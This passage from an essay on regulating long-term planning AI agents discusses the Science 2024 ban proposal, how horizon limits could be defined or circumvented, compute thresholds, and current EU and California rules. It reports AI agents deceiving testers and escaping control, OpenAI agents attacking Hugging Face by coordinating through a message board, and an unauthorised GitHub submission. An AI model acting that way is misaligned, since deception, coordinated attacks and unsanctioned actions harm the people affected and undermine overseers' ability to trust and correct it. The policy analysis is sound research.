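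Good forecasts are expensive, though. AI judges would be cheaper than people, but in METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Until AI judges improve, a developer who prefers step-by-step approval for hard-to-check work has to pay people to do much of the judging.

### A proposal to ban long-term planners

If competition makes voluntary limits too hard to keep, governments could impose them. Michael Cohen, who worked on the sealed-room agent BoMAI, proposed this with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not developers trained them by reinforcement learning, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. They conclude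 that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

The argument about testing separates this from a rule that lets a developer release any model that passes. A deceptively aligned agent would also pass, so passing is weak evidence of safety for the agents that would be most dangerous. OpenAI's experience in July only partly supports this argument, since its tests missed serious misbehaviour mainly because they were too short.

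The hardest question for such a law is how to define "long-term". Regulators could inspect an optimisation horizon, since the episode length and discount factor are in the training code. But a developer could get round a limit on it by scoring single steps on their probable effects years later. A limit on METR's time horizon would be easy to test, but it would ban an agent that spends a week translating a program and has no goals beyond that task. Cohen and colleagues have most reason to worry about the goal horizon, which nobody can reliably measure. A ban on episodes longer than a month would be clear, but no developer has described episodes anywhere near that long.

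The effect of a limit on episode length also depends on which of the three accounts of METR's trend is right. If agents need longer episodes to learn longer tasks, the limit would hold back the agents it targets. If skills learned in short episodes carry over to long tasks, developers could train within the limit and still get agents that plan for weeks. If long tasks can be split up, customers would lose little, because teams of short-term agents could do much of the same work. But splitting also makes it harder to regulate agents one at a time. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked in separate episodes but coordinated through a message board.

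Controlling resources is also difficult because laws usually treat training computation as a rough guide to a model's danger, and *METR Time Horizons* suggests that this relationship can change quickly. Before 2024, computation and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year. In 2024 and 2025, time horizons grew much faster, while the growth of computation did not speed up to match. After two years, time horizons were about ten times as long as the old rate would have made them, so a limit set in early 2024 using the old relationship would have let through agents that could do tasks about ten times as long as intended.

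*Position* (2025), a paper by Osogami of IBM Research, proposes that governments regulate agents by how autonomously they operate, which regulators could judge from the sequences of actions the agents take without a person. This measure is closer than computation to what worries Cohen and colleagues, and regulators could apply it to a model after its release. It would still have missed some short actions with lasting effects, such as the unauthorised GitHub submission by OpenAI's model.

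No government seems to have adopted the ban. Parts of the reporting proposal have counterparts in law, though these don't single out long-term planners. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the concern in the *Science* article, since it lists long-term planning among the capabilities that developers should consider when looking for systemic risks. None of these rules requires developers to publish the length of their training episodes.
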